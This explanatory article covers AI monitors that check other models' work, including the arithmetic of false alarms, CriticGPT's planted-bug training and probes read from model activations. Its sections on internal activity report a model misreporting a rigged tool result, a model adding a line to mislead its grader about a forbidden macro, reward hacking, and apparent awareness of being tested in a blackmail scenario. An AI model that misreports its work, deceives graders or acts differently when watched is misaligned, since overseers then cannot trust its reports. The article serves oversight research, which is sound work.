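# AI models that check other AI models: finding errors people cannot specify, and the errors the checking adds

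## What a monitor does and how its mistakes are counted

AI developers and researchers increasingly use one AI model to look for mistakes in another's work. A large example comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, for 42% of the results. Within days of the release OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. OSVerify, a reviewing system from a group that includes the Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu, uses one AI agent to propose possible errors and another to try to validate each proposal. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group ran OSVerify on eleven of the OpenAI papers and that it found mistakes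 in every one. Liu selected the cases and helped to build the system, so the eleven papers are a poor guide to how often OSVerify succeeds.

OSVerify is a *monitor*, a model that examines another model's output, reasoning or internal activity for errors. The model it checks, OpenAI's internal model, is the *monitored model*. Models that researchers call critics, verifiers, judges or automated reviewers are also monitors. A *flag* is a monitor's report that something is wrong.

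Lean applies fixed rules of logic to a proof written in a formal language, so it is not a monitor in this sense. Where such a check is available, it is more reliable than any model's opinion. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps by running several proof-checking programs, so nobody has to read every line. But most work has no such program to check it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) points out that even in mathematics, only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, and an expert still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the original problem meant.

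For most of what models produce, the alternative to a monitor is a person, and human checking has two problems. The first arises in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward whatever earns high ratings, so it does not penalize flaws the raters overlook. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worried that a model trained this way might learn to give answers that look good and are systematically wrong. Raters do overlook flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a monitor trained at OpenAI that found hundreds of errors in training answers that human raters had called flawless.

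The other problem is the volume of code. Code output per engineer at Anthropic grew by 200% in a year, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes developers skimming many changes they would once have read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that AI agents had submitted to popular software projects. About 61% had no recorded review. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a record, so the share that went unread is probably lower. Where there was discussion, agents wrote 72% of the comments.

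### Detecting, locating and correcting

"Finding a mistake" can mean three different jobs. *Detection* is judging that something is wrong, *location* is saying what is wrong and where, and *correction* is producing a version without the mistake. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on roughly these jobs as separate tasks. In one of their examples, a story about a king who does all the work himself turns out to take place inside the video game Minecraft, but a model's summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom. Detection here is judging that the summary has a flaw, location is pointing out that it leaves out the video game, and correction is writing a new summary that puts the kingdom in Minecraft.

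A model can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones with their ability to write critiques. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew. They took this to mean that large models still had knowledge about flaws that they did not put into words.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) tested the language models of the time on mistakes in chains of reasoning. The models generally struggled to find the mistake, even in clear-cut cases, but when the researchers told them where it was, their final answers improved on all five reasoning tasks. Models have changed a great deal since then, but later work has still found that locating mistakes is hard. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had trouble finding the first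 wrong step in a student's solution even when they were given the reference solution. Giving them a corrected version of the student's own solution helped, presumably because the error is then where two otherwise similar texts diverge.

An economist had much the same experience with stronger models. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes asking several AI models about published theoretical papers, including a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole with a flawed proof. Every time, the model first responded that the proof was correct. The flaw emerged only because the economist already knew which part to ask about, and the best model could then follow the argument and do the algebra. The economist concludes that AI has made a suspected flaw easier to check but does not yet reliably replace the person who suspects it.

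How a monitor searches may matter as much as how strong it is. Liu describes a number theory draft, on a quantity called the Manin constant, that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex (running on GPT-6 Astra) reviewed over twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify found one while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the one behind Codex. This is a single case from OSVerify's own developers, but it fits with *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), where models located their own errors more accurately when they had set out their reasoning in a fixed structure than in free-flowing text. Better location also led to better correction. Models that restarted from a point before their first error did better than models that kept the faulty steps. The true error positions in that study were determined by agreement among three other models,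 so they are also monitors' verdicts.

### Counting mistakes

A monitor can make two kinds of mistakes: a *miss*, when it does not flag a real error, and a *false alarm*, when it flags correct work. Four rates follow from these.

- *Recall* is the share of real errors that the monitor flags.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct work that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of its flags that point to real errors.
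- The *base error rate* is a fact about the monitored model: the share of its outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them.

A monitor with high recall and a low false-alarm rate can still have low precision. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them wrong, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 of the 100 wrong outputs and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only about 15% of the outputs it flags are wrong.

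| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All outputs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flags, 90 are true. Precision is about 15%, and someone who works through the flags will find nothing wrong in more than five cases out of six. The reason is that correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a small slice of the correct ones is larger than nearly all of the wrong ones. In general:

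$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base error rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{base error rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1 - \text{base error rate})}$$

With the same monitor, precision rises to 67% at a base error rate of 10% and drops below 2% at a base error rate of 0.1%. So when the monitored model improves, the flags of an unchanged monitor become less trustworthy. For precision to reach even 50% in the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

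Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, does not show any of this. The monitor in the example gives the right verdict on 9,495 outputs, or 95%. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 99% but find no errors. The monitor in the example may still be useful despite its 15% precision. Only about one in a thousand of the outputs it leaves unflagged is wrong, compared with one in a hundred at the start, and a person can find most of the errors by reading 585 outputs instead of 10,000. Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how much harm a missed error does and what happens to the 495 correct outputs it flags.

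A monitor can always catch more errors by flagging more answers, so recall and false alarms also tend to rise and fall together. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports a case where recall rose while the share of correct answers left alone fell sharply.

Measured precision varies widely. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on SPOT, a collection of scientific papers with known errors. The best result came from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision, or about fifteen false flags for every true one. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs with human proofs of the same propositions and flagged 29 errors. Two experts checked all 29 and confirmed 26, a precision of about 90%. All three false alarms arose because the human proof covered cubes as well as squares. The proposition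 asked only about squares, but the judge marked the AI proofs down for omitting cubes. The two precision figures come from different models on different tasks with different base error rates, so the gap between them does not measure progress.

Precision is easier to measure than recall because it only requires checking the monitor's flags. Measuring recall also requires searching the work the monitor approved for errors it missed. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent with a built-in verifier, on 700 problems of Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians reached a firm verdict on 200 of these and found 137, or 68.5%, fundamentally flawed, which means the verifier missed at least 137 errors. The team did not have enough experts to grade the rest, so recall remains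 unknown, but the counts set an upper limit. Even if all 488 remaining answers were wrong and the verifier stopped every one, it caught at most 488 of 625 errors, or 78%.

The filter was still useful, since it cut the reading by more than two thirds and left 63 correct answers among those that remained. But 50 of those 63 were valid mathematics that answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. If those also count as errors, the number of misses rises from 137 to 187. None of these rates can be interpreted until someone has decided what counts as an error.

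### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for monitors relies on the intuitive idea that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. For example, checking a completed Sudoku only requires confirming that each digit appears once in every row, column and box, but completing one takes a search that becomes impractically long for very large grids. The training system in *RLVE* (2025) takes advantage of this by blanking out cells of a finished grid to make a puzzle and grading a model's answer by the rules alone, so it never has to solve the puzzle.

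*The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that researchers use the phrase "generation-verification gap" for several different things. The gap can be computational, as in Sudoku, where a solution is easier to check than to find. It can be factual, as when it is easier to recognise a name on a list than to recall it. It can also be aesthetic, as when a model can prefer a better piece of writing that it could not have written. Evidence for one kind does not carry over to the others, so a weak monitor that could police a strong model on tasks like Sudoku may not be able to do so on other tasks.

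For some tasks, checking an answer is harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains when this can happen. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two, so checking is never much harder than producing. Someone who can only check, however, might have to try every possible answer in turn to find the correct one. When there are more correct answers, producing gets easier because any one of them will do, but the checker still has to judge whichever answer is submitted. For example, suppose the task is to draw two networks that can't be made identical by rearranging their points. Producing such a pair is trivial, because giving one network an extra link is enough. Checking an arbitrary pair with equal numbers of points and links can be hard. A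 long report, a software design or a research plan has a great many acceptable versions, so it is much less obvious that the monitor has the easier job.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), the most direct test on language models, had three models write solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then check their own steps, with human annotators supplying the correct verdicts. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, with exceptions on only a few problems. A checker that approved every step would get a score equal to the share written correctly, so the models did better than blanket approval. This is encouraging, but it does not show that they could find most of the errors. The results of *LLMs cannot spot math errors* also suggest that skill at solving problems has little bearing on skill at detecting errors in solutions.

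A second version of the hope is that people who read the flags can confirm a bug more easily than they could find it themselves. Saunders and colleagues relied on this version. When they had people look for flaws in summaries, those given a model's critiques found about 50% more than those without. This version can hold even when the monitor's own task is very hard, provided that a person can tell a good flag from a bad one. Both versions are hypotheses about particular tasks, and each needs testing wherever someone proposes to rely on it.

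A monitor can also find errors without making the whole system better. In June 2026 the First Proof project gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems and had specialists grade the answers. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the winner, which solved six problems, was a system from ETH Zurich in which a council of three chatbots vetted or improved ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT on its own came third. A system from Princeton came last. It also wrapped a chatbot in extra machinery, but it ran mainly on Gemini, so its lower ranking may be due to the underlying model.

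Anyone deciding whether to rely on a monitor therefore needs to know whether it can find errors that people cannot specify in advance, and whether the whole system makes fewer errors after a person or another model acts on the monitor's flags.

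## What it means for people to be unable to specify an error

People can specify an error if they can write a rule that identifies it before anyone has looked at the work. An error is *unspecifiable* when nobody can write such a rule. A reader can usually say what is wrong with a bad summary after reading it, but that description may not help with the next summary. People notice some unspecifiable errors unaided, can verify others only once someone points them out, and cannot verify the rest even then. Together with specifiable errors, these make four cases.

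| Kind of error | Can a rule pick it out? | Do people notice it unaided? | Can people verify it once shown? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-checkable | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | A wrong digit in a sum |
| Recognisable | No | Yes | Yes | A smile that looks forced |
| Confirmable | No | Often not | Yes | A security hole of a kind nobody has seen before |
| Unconfirmable | No | No | No | A wrong long-range forecast in a climate plan |

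Saunders and colleagues built several of their tests around errors that a rule can catch. One example answer gives 505,579 + 900,050 as 1,505,629, which is 100,000 too high. People might easily overlook the wrong digit in a long column of sums, but a program that redoes the addition will catch this and any other addition mistake, without anyone having to predict which digit will be wrong.

The forced smile is also their example. Someone may know how to smile for a camera and still struggle to say why another person's smile looks inauthentic. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) studied such judgements by comparing people's comments on photographs with those of nine models. One photographer was unsure whether the blur all over a picture was a mistake. The human commenters diagnosed its cause, while the smaller models praised it as selective focus that created depth. Measuring the blur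 with software would not settle whether it is a fault, since some photographers want blur. For another picture, the commenters split two to one on whether the scene was too dark. When people disagree like that, it is unclear whether there is an error to find.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known description of such knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." His example is a familiar face, which people can pick out among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi considered the objection that police can help a witness convey a face by assembling a likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. He replied that the witness still has to match the remembered features to the pictures, and cannot say how that is done. The police method uses examples to pass on knowledge that nobody can put into a rule, and a monitor might learn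 in a similar way, but the method doesn't produce a definition that anyone could inspect.

Saunders and colleagues tested how well people find confirmable errors with and without a model's help. They asked some of their raters to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and to note what it was. Other raters then looked for flaws, and found the intended one 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a model's critiques. A purer, hypothetical case is a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Nobody can write a rule for it or label code as containing it, but a programmer could verify it if a monitor pointed it out.

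An error is unconfirmable when the criticism is as hard to check as the work. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking a model how to solve climate change. Judging the answer involves difficult economic questions that depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. If a monitor flags the plan because its cost forecast is too low, a reader has no way to choose between the plan's forecast and the monitor's.

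None of these labels is permanent. A specialist may immediately notice an error that a lay reader could not verify even with help, and once someone discovers the security vulnerability, others can write a program to scan for it. Whether an error is "unspecifiable" therefore depends on the people looking for it and the time, tools and knowledge they have.

### Detecting a flaw without being able to describe it

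Models can also do more than they can put into words. Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to measure this by scoring three abilities of the same model on one scale:

- **Generation (G):** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination (D):** the model writes two answers and estimates the probability that each contains a flaw. The researchers keep the answer with the lower probability and measure its quality.
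- **Critique (C):** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the problem is. The researchers keep the answer that comes off better and measure its quality.

Each gap is the difference between two of these scores. The generator-discriminator gap, D − G, measures how well a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. The generator-critique gap, C − G, measures how much the model's critiques help a person tell them apart. The discriminator-critique gap, D − C, measures how much of the model's ability to detect flaws is missing from its critiques.

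One measure of quality was how often people preferred the kept answer to an ordinary one. Generation scores 50% by construction, and a perfect selector scores 75%. Half the time, the ordinary answer is the one the selector kept, which counts as half a win. Otherwise, the kept answer wins outright, so the score is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

The first two gaps were positive wherever the models could do the task at all. The discriminator-critique gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap can be negative because of how the researchers measured critique. A model can offer a criticism it has little confidence in and leave the person to reject it if it is wrong, whereas the discriminator gets no such help.

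A positive gap has several possible explanations. One is that some evidence of a flaw is statistical, and a heuristic can be right most of the time without giving anyone a reason to cite. The model's internal organisation may also contribute. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a model can report only a privileged set of its internal representations, while a much larger volume of processing is automatic. A flaw that affects only the automatic processing could change the model's score without appearing in its critique. This is a conjecture, since the study examined models' processing in general and not critiques specifically.

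Saunders and colleagues themselves suggest that their discriminator might instead have recognised which rater wrote a summary from its style, and learned that some raters make more mistakes. It would then predict flaws fairly well without detecting any, so a positive gap does not prove hidden knowledge of the flaw. The summary results also depend on raters' judgements of quality, and the same study showed that those raters overlook a lot.

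The discriminator-critique gap matters to people using a monitor because a score alone gives them nothing to verify. If the monitor can only indicate that something is probably wrong, they still can't find an error that they could confirm if it were shown to them.

These measurements come from models older than ChatGPT. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) later compared critiquing with answering, though not discrimination with critique, using GPT-5.4 to judge eight other models. The models answered between 16% and 99% of the questions correctly, but when they acted as critics, their verdicts matched GPT-5.4's 88% to 96% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet reached 95.3% agreement as a critic. This supports the idea that a weak model can check a strong one. However, agreement with a stronger model does not establish that a verdict is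 correct, and like overall accuracy, it can be high for a critic that mostly repeats the most common verdict.

### The argument that a monitor can catch such errors

The case for using monitors on unspecifiable errors needs three premises:

1. The error leaves a trace in the material the monitor examines.
2. Something other than a written definition can teach the monitor to read that trace.
3. People can find out whether the monitor's verdicts are right.

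If all three premises hold for some kind of error, a monitor can catch it and people can have grounds for trusting the monitor, even though nobody has defined the error. Each can fail separately.

### Where an error leaves a trace

A monitor may have access to the monitored model's output, its written reasoning (the working a model produces before its answer) or its internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 that shows how much the choice matters. Anthropic's testers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code-running tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different result.

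A monitor that read only the final answer would find it correct, while one that read the full record would see that the model had misreported the tool's result but could not tell why. Readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. References to deception appeared in those readings only when the model wrote the wrong report, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

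Written reasoning often makes such explanations easy to find, but it may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro although its instructions forbade macros, and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. A simple text search could have caught the macro, but the internal readings also described the added line as a way to mislead the grader, which nothing the model wrote mentioned.

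Internal activity consists of *activations*, long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translate them into words with two further models, which start as copies of the monitored model. A verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and a reconstructor $R$ receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error of the round trip:

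$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

A text that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the verbalizer improves by including more of what the activation encodes. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

A method that takes less compute is a *probe*, a small detector that computes a score directly from the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task through a shortcut instead of doing what its developers wanted. The researchers averaged the activations from contrasting groups of simple code examples and used the difference between the averages as a direction to look for in new activations. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that its probes caught cases missed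 by monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The main objection to the first premise is that these successes mostly involve models whose activations already encode the problem. The model that misreported the tool's result had the correct figure available internally, and a model that games a test often represents the test as something to game. But when a model makes an honest mistake, such as repeating a false date it learned in training, its activations may look just as they would for a true date.

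The trace can be outside the model, which answers the objection for errors that conflict with something the monitor can consult. A summary that leaves out the video game conflicts with the story it summarises, whatever the summarising model computed. A false date conflicts with an archive, which the monitor may be able to search. But a forecast that will turn out wrong in thirty years may conflict with nothing available today, and in that case even a highly skilled monitor can't detect the error.

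### What can teach a monitor to read the trace

People who cannot define an error can still supply examples of it. Goodfire's researchers trained probes on contrasting examples, so they did not have to write a rule covering every way of cheating. They report that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. Later sections cover other sources of training signal, including deliberately planted errors and consistency between answers.

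A monitor can also learn things from examples that nobody intended. If it is trained on people's labels, it will learn to overlook what those people overlooked, so it cannot learn from them about a security vulnerability they had never heard of. It may also learn to detect a feature that often accompanies the error instead of the error itself, as the discriminator of Saunders and colleagues might have done with writing style. Removing human labels does not solve this. The translation method above uses none, but its training rewards texts that help to rebuild an activation, whether or not they are true. Its explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such false claims stayed about as common throughout training, even as the explanations became more informative.

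To catch errors that labellers miss, Saunders and colleagues suggest training the monitor to predict whether a person would accept a criticism after checking it. A monitor that has learned to recognise verifiable criticisms might describe the undiscovered vulnerability, and a programmer could then confirm it. The proposal is speculative, and it works only if the monitor can already find the vulnerability and describe it.

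Researchers can check whether a monitor has learned a convenient substitute for the error by examining what it responds to. Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activated its cheating signal. One described computer makers designing machines to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the simple code examples used to produce the signal, which is good evidence that the signal tracks something broader than a quirk of those examples. It is weaker evidence about which behaviours should count as cheating. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three common tests, but its description of reward hacking includes reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying solutions from memory. Counting only the copying might give a much lower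 figure.

### How people can find out whether the verdicts are right

The third premise has a more basic problem. People use a monitor because they cannot find the errors themselves, so they may judge its reports poorly. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

They tested this with the deliberately flawed summaries. The people who had written the summaries judged other raters' criticisms, and considered 71% valid when the raters had help from a model and 73% when they did not. So the help did not lead raters to accept noticeably more bad criticisms. But the task took people about ten minutes at most, and anyone could settle a dispute by rereading the passage, so the result may not carry over to a long proof or an unfamiliar codebase.

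A monitor's finding sometimes leads to evidence that people can check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to a message written in English. Well before the reply began, the translated activations repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The fault was easy to confirm, although it would have been hard to write a rule for it in advance.

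Other findings can't be checked in a comparable way. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and the testers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. It did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. However, its translated activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that reading is right, the model's good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, but nobody can confirm the reading by looking up what the model took the situation to be.

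Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the readings changed when they should. They compared tests with ordinary use, edited test scenarios to make them more realistic, and altered the activations to strengthen or weaken the model's apparent suspicion. The readings moved in the predicted direction each time, even in transcripts where the model had written almost nothing about being tested. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

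This is evidence that the method tracks something related to suspicion of being tested, but only on average. A method's results can shift correctly across hundreds of transcripts and still be wrong about the one an investigator is reading. The researchers also hand-graded 186 explanations and agreed with their automatic grader 97% of the time, but this shows only that the grader interpreted the explanations correctly. The explanations themselves could still be false.

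### Which errors the argument covers

The argument is unnecessary for rule-checkable errors, since a program can apply the rule. For recognisable errors, it holds wherever people largely agree, because they can supply examples of the fault and test the monitor by looking at what it flags. The monitor mainly lets them check more output, since they could have found the errors themselves with enough time. Where people disagree, as over the dark photograph, a monitor can at best predict what a particular person would object to.

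The argument is most valuable for confirmable errors, because a monitor can find errors that people would otherwise miss. We still don't know, for each new kind of error, whether it leaves a trace and whether the monitor has learned to read that trace. But people can settle the third premise by checking each flag, although the monitor's recall remains unknown.

When nobody can confirm an error, the third premise fails for individual verdicts, and researchers can only test a monitor indirectly. In a test that Saunders and colleagues propose, non-experts judge the work with a monitor's help, and experts who can recognise the errors grade the result. This shows whether the monitor helps people with errors they could not find alone, but it doesn't cover errors that the experts can't find either. For those, researchers can only assume that a monitor that did well on checkable work does equally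 well on the rest. The assumption may be reasonable when the two kinds of work are similar. It is hardest to justify for a question like the climate plan, where nobody has a set of confirmed errors to compare with.

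## Training a monitor on errors planted on purpose

People can create examples of errors they can't define. No programmer can write a rule that picks out every subtle bug, but a competent one can break a working function in a way that is hard to notice and record the change. That record provides *ground truth* for that one function, a correct label that doesn't depend on any monitor. Ordinary labels omit errors that people overlook, but the person who planted an error knows where it is even if it is very hard to find.

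Saunders and colleagues had planted flaws in summaries to test how well people could find them. In 2024, OpenAI used planted errors to train CriticGPT.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that commented on short pieces of code, mostly Python, that ChatGPT had written. Much stronger monitors exist now, but McAleese and colleagues documented every step of their method, and researchers still use its central idea. Training went as follows:

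1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers asked them to run an existing critic on the altered code three times and check that it missed the bug at least once. They did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rated whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained trivial complaints or faults that did not exist, and how good it was overall.
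3. The researchers trained a *reward model*, which reads a critique and predicts how highly contractors would rank it.
4. They then used reinforcement learning to push the critic toward critiques that the reward model scored highly.
5. When CriticGPT reviewed a new answer, a search procedure made it write 28 critiques and picked one.

The search worked by forcing the critic to quote another passage from the code and comment on it. It began with four critiques, kept the two with the highest scores, and wrote four continuations of each. It repeated this until it had 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques. The winner was the one with the highest value of

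$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a number that the researchers choose. A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also contain more false claims. The researchers could therefore change this balance without retraining the critic.

Planting bugs helps most when contractors rank critiques. A contractor who knows about a bug can easily see which critiques mention it. Without that knowledge, they have to judge obscure technical claims on their merits, and they may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug.

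McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on rankings for unaltered code. These critics did much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people graded this comparison. The researchers suspect that inconsistent rankings produced a worse reward model. The critics may also have had fewer errors to learn from, because unaltered code often contains no serious bug.

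### What CriticGPT caught

To test CriticGPT on errors that had not been planted, the researchers collected code in which ChatGPT had made a mistake and a rater had caught it. They compared CriticGPT's critiques with those of contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. These contractors could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each item. Other contractors, who did not know where each critique came from, preferred CriticGPT's in 63% of comparisons. For planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time.

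The human reviewers were experienced, but McAleese and colleagues note that some people could surely outperform the models. They attribute most of the gap to three causes, in order of importance: the reviewers made fewer comments, the reviewers sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as how a particular software library works, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. Somebody had already found the natural errors, so the 63% figure is weak evidence about errors that people overlook.

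In a second test, the researchers looked for those errors by running CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT's training answers that a rater had called flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

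The 24% figure covers answers that CriticGPT had flagged as suspicious, while the 6% figure comes from a separate check without critiques. The difference therefore does not measure how much a critique helps someone judge a given answer, but it does suggest that the flags led people to serious problems much more often than a second reading would have. Some of those problems may not have been real, since OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing a fault the model made up.

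An early critic made no significant difference to how often contractors chose the correct solution to difficult programming-contest problems. For each problem, the contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions, one of which passed all the tests, and could not run either. The researchers suspect the critic did not help because it had only one attempt at each critique, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution to such problems.

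### The faults CriticGPT invented

An *invented fault* is a specific problem that a monitor describes but does not exist. A *nitpick* is a complaint about a real problem too minor to matter. CriticGPT's critiques contained more of both than human critiques did, but fewer than ChatGPT's.

In one published sample, CriticGPT's output included both a useful comment and an unhelpful one. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly identified this as insecure, because a folder whose name starts with the same characters would also pass the check. Its other comment criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task didn't require writing to them. In a sample about encryption, the researchers note that at least one of CriticGPT's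 comments describes a bug that isn't there.

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented more faults also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues could choose a point along this trade-off by changing $\lambda$, but they didn't know which point was best for people using the critiques to rate answers.

In the human and critic teams, a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique, often deleting comments or keeping them unchanged and less often adding new ones. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented faults and nitpicks, though still more than critiques by people working alone. At the same level of completeness, the teams produced fewer of both than CriticGPT did at any setting of its search.

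Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time, no better than the 63% for CriticGPT alone. So the editing made the critiques more accurate without making raters like them more. The teams still had a higher rate of spurious comments than unaided people, so the editors evidently left some in.

Current models still flag correct work. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) offered the public a tool that reviews research papers. Users disliked 283 of its comments, and an AI judge classified 39% of these as false alarms and 17% as nitpicks. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these percentages don't measure how often the tool was wrong.

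*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) measured false alarms more directly. Six current models reviewed short Python and Java programs, some correct and some with a planted bug. The models missed about 1% of the buggy programs but rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix, they rejected 16.0% of the correct programs.

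However, Farrag then found real defects in 79 of the 424 programs labelled correct. With corrected labels, the false-alarm rates fell to 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for a verdict with an explanation and a fix. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected, so the corrected rates may be slightly too low. Either way, asking for more detail led to more false alarms. The study also shows a weakness in tests that use planted errors. They usually treat the original work as correct, so a monitor can lose marks for finding an error that nobody planted.

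When bugs are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 5.9% makes most flags false. The rate can be far higher on other work. Farrag cites *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), in which twelve models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

When Farrag's models correctly rejected a short program, they nearly always gave the right reason. According to AI judges, 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. When Farrag tested the judges, they correctly classified all 60 of the harder test explanations, half of which blamed the wrong line.

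### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A monitor that learns from planted errors might learn to detect signs of tampering instead of mistakes. McAleese and colleagues checked for obvious signs by training other models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled to tell them apart, so the planted bugs had no obvious signs of tampering.

But the planted bugs were still more severe on average than natural ones, and harder for people to catch. Without the search step, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural errors, it could be less thorough than the standard ChatGPT, which had much more training. It had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a comparable amount of training, so some of what it learned from planted bugs carried over to natural ones.

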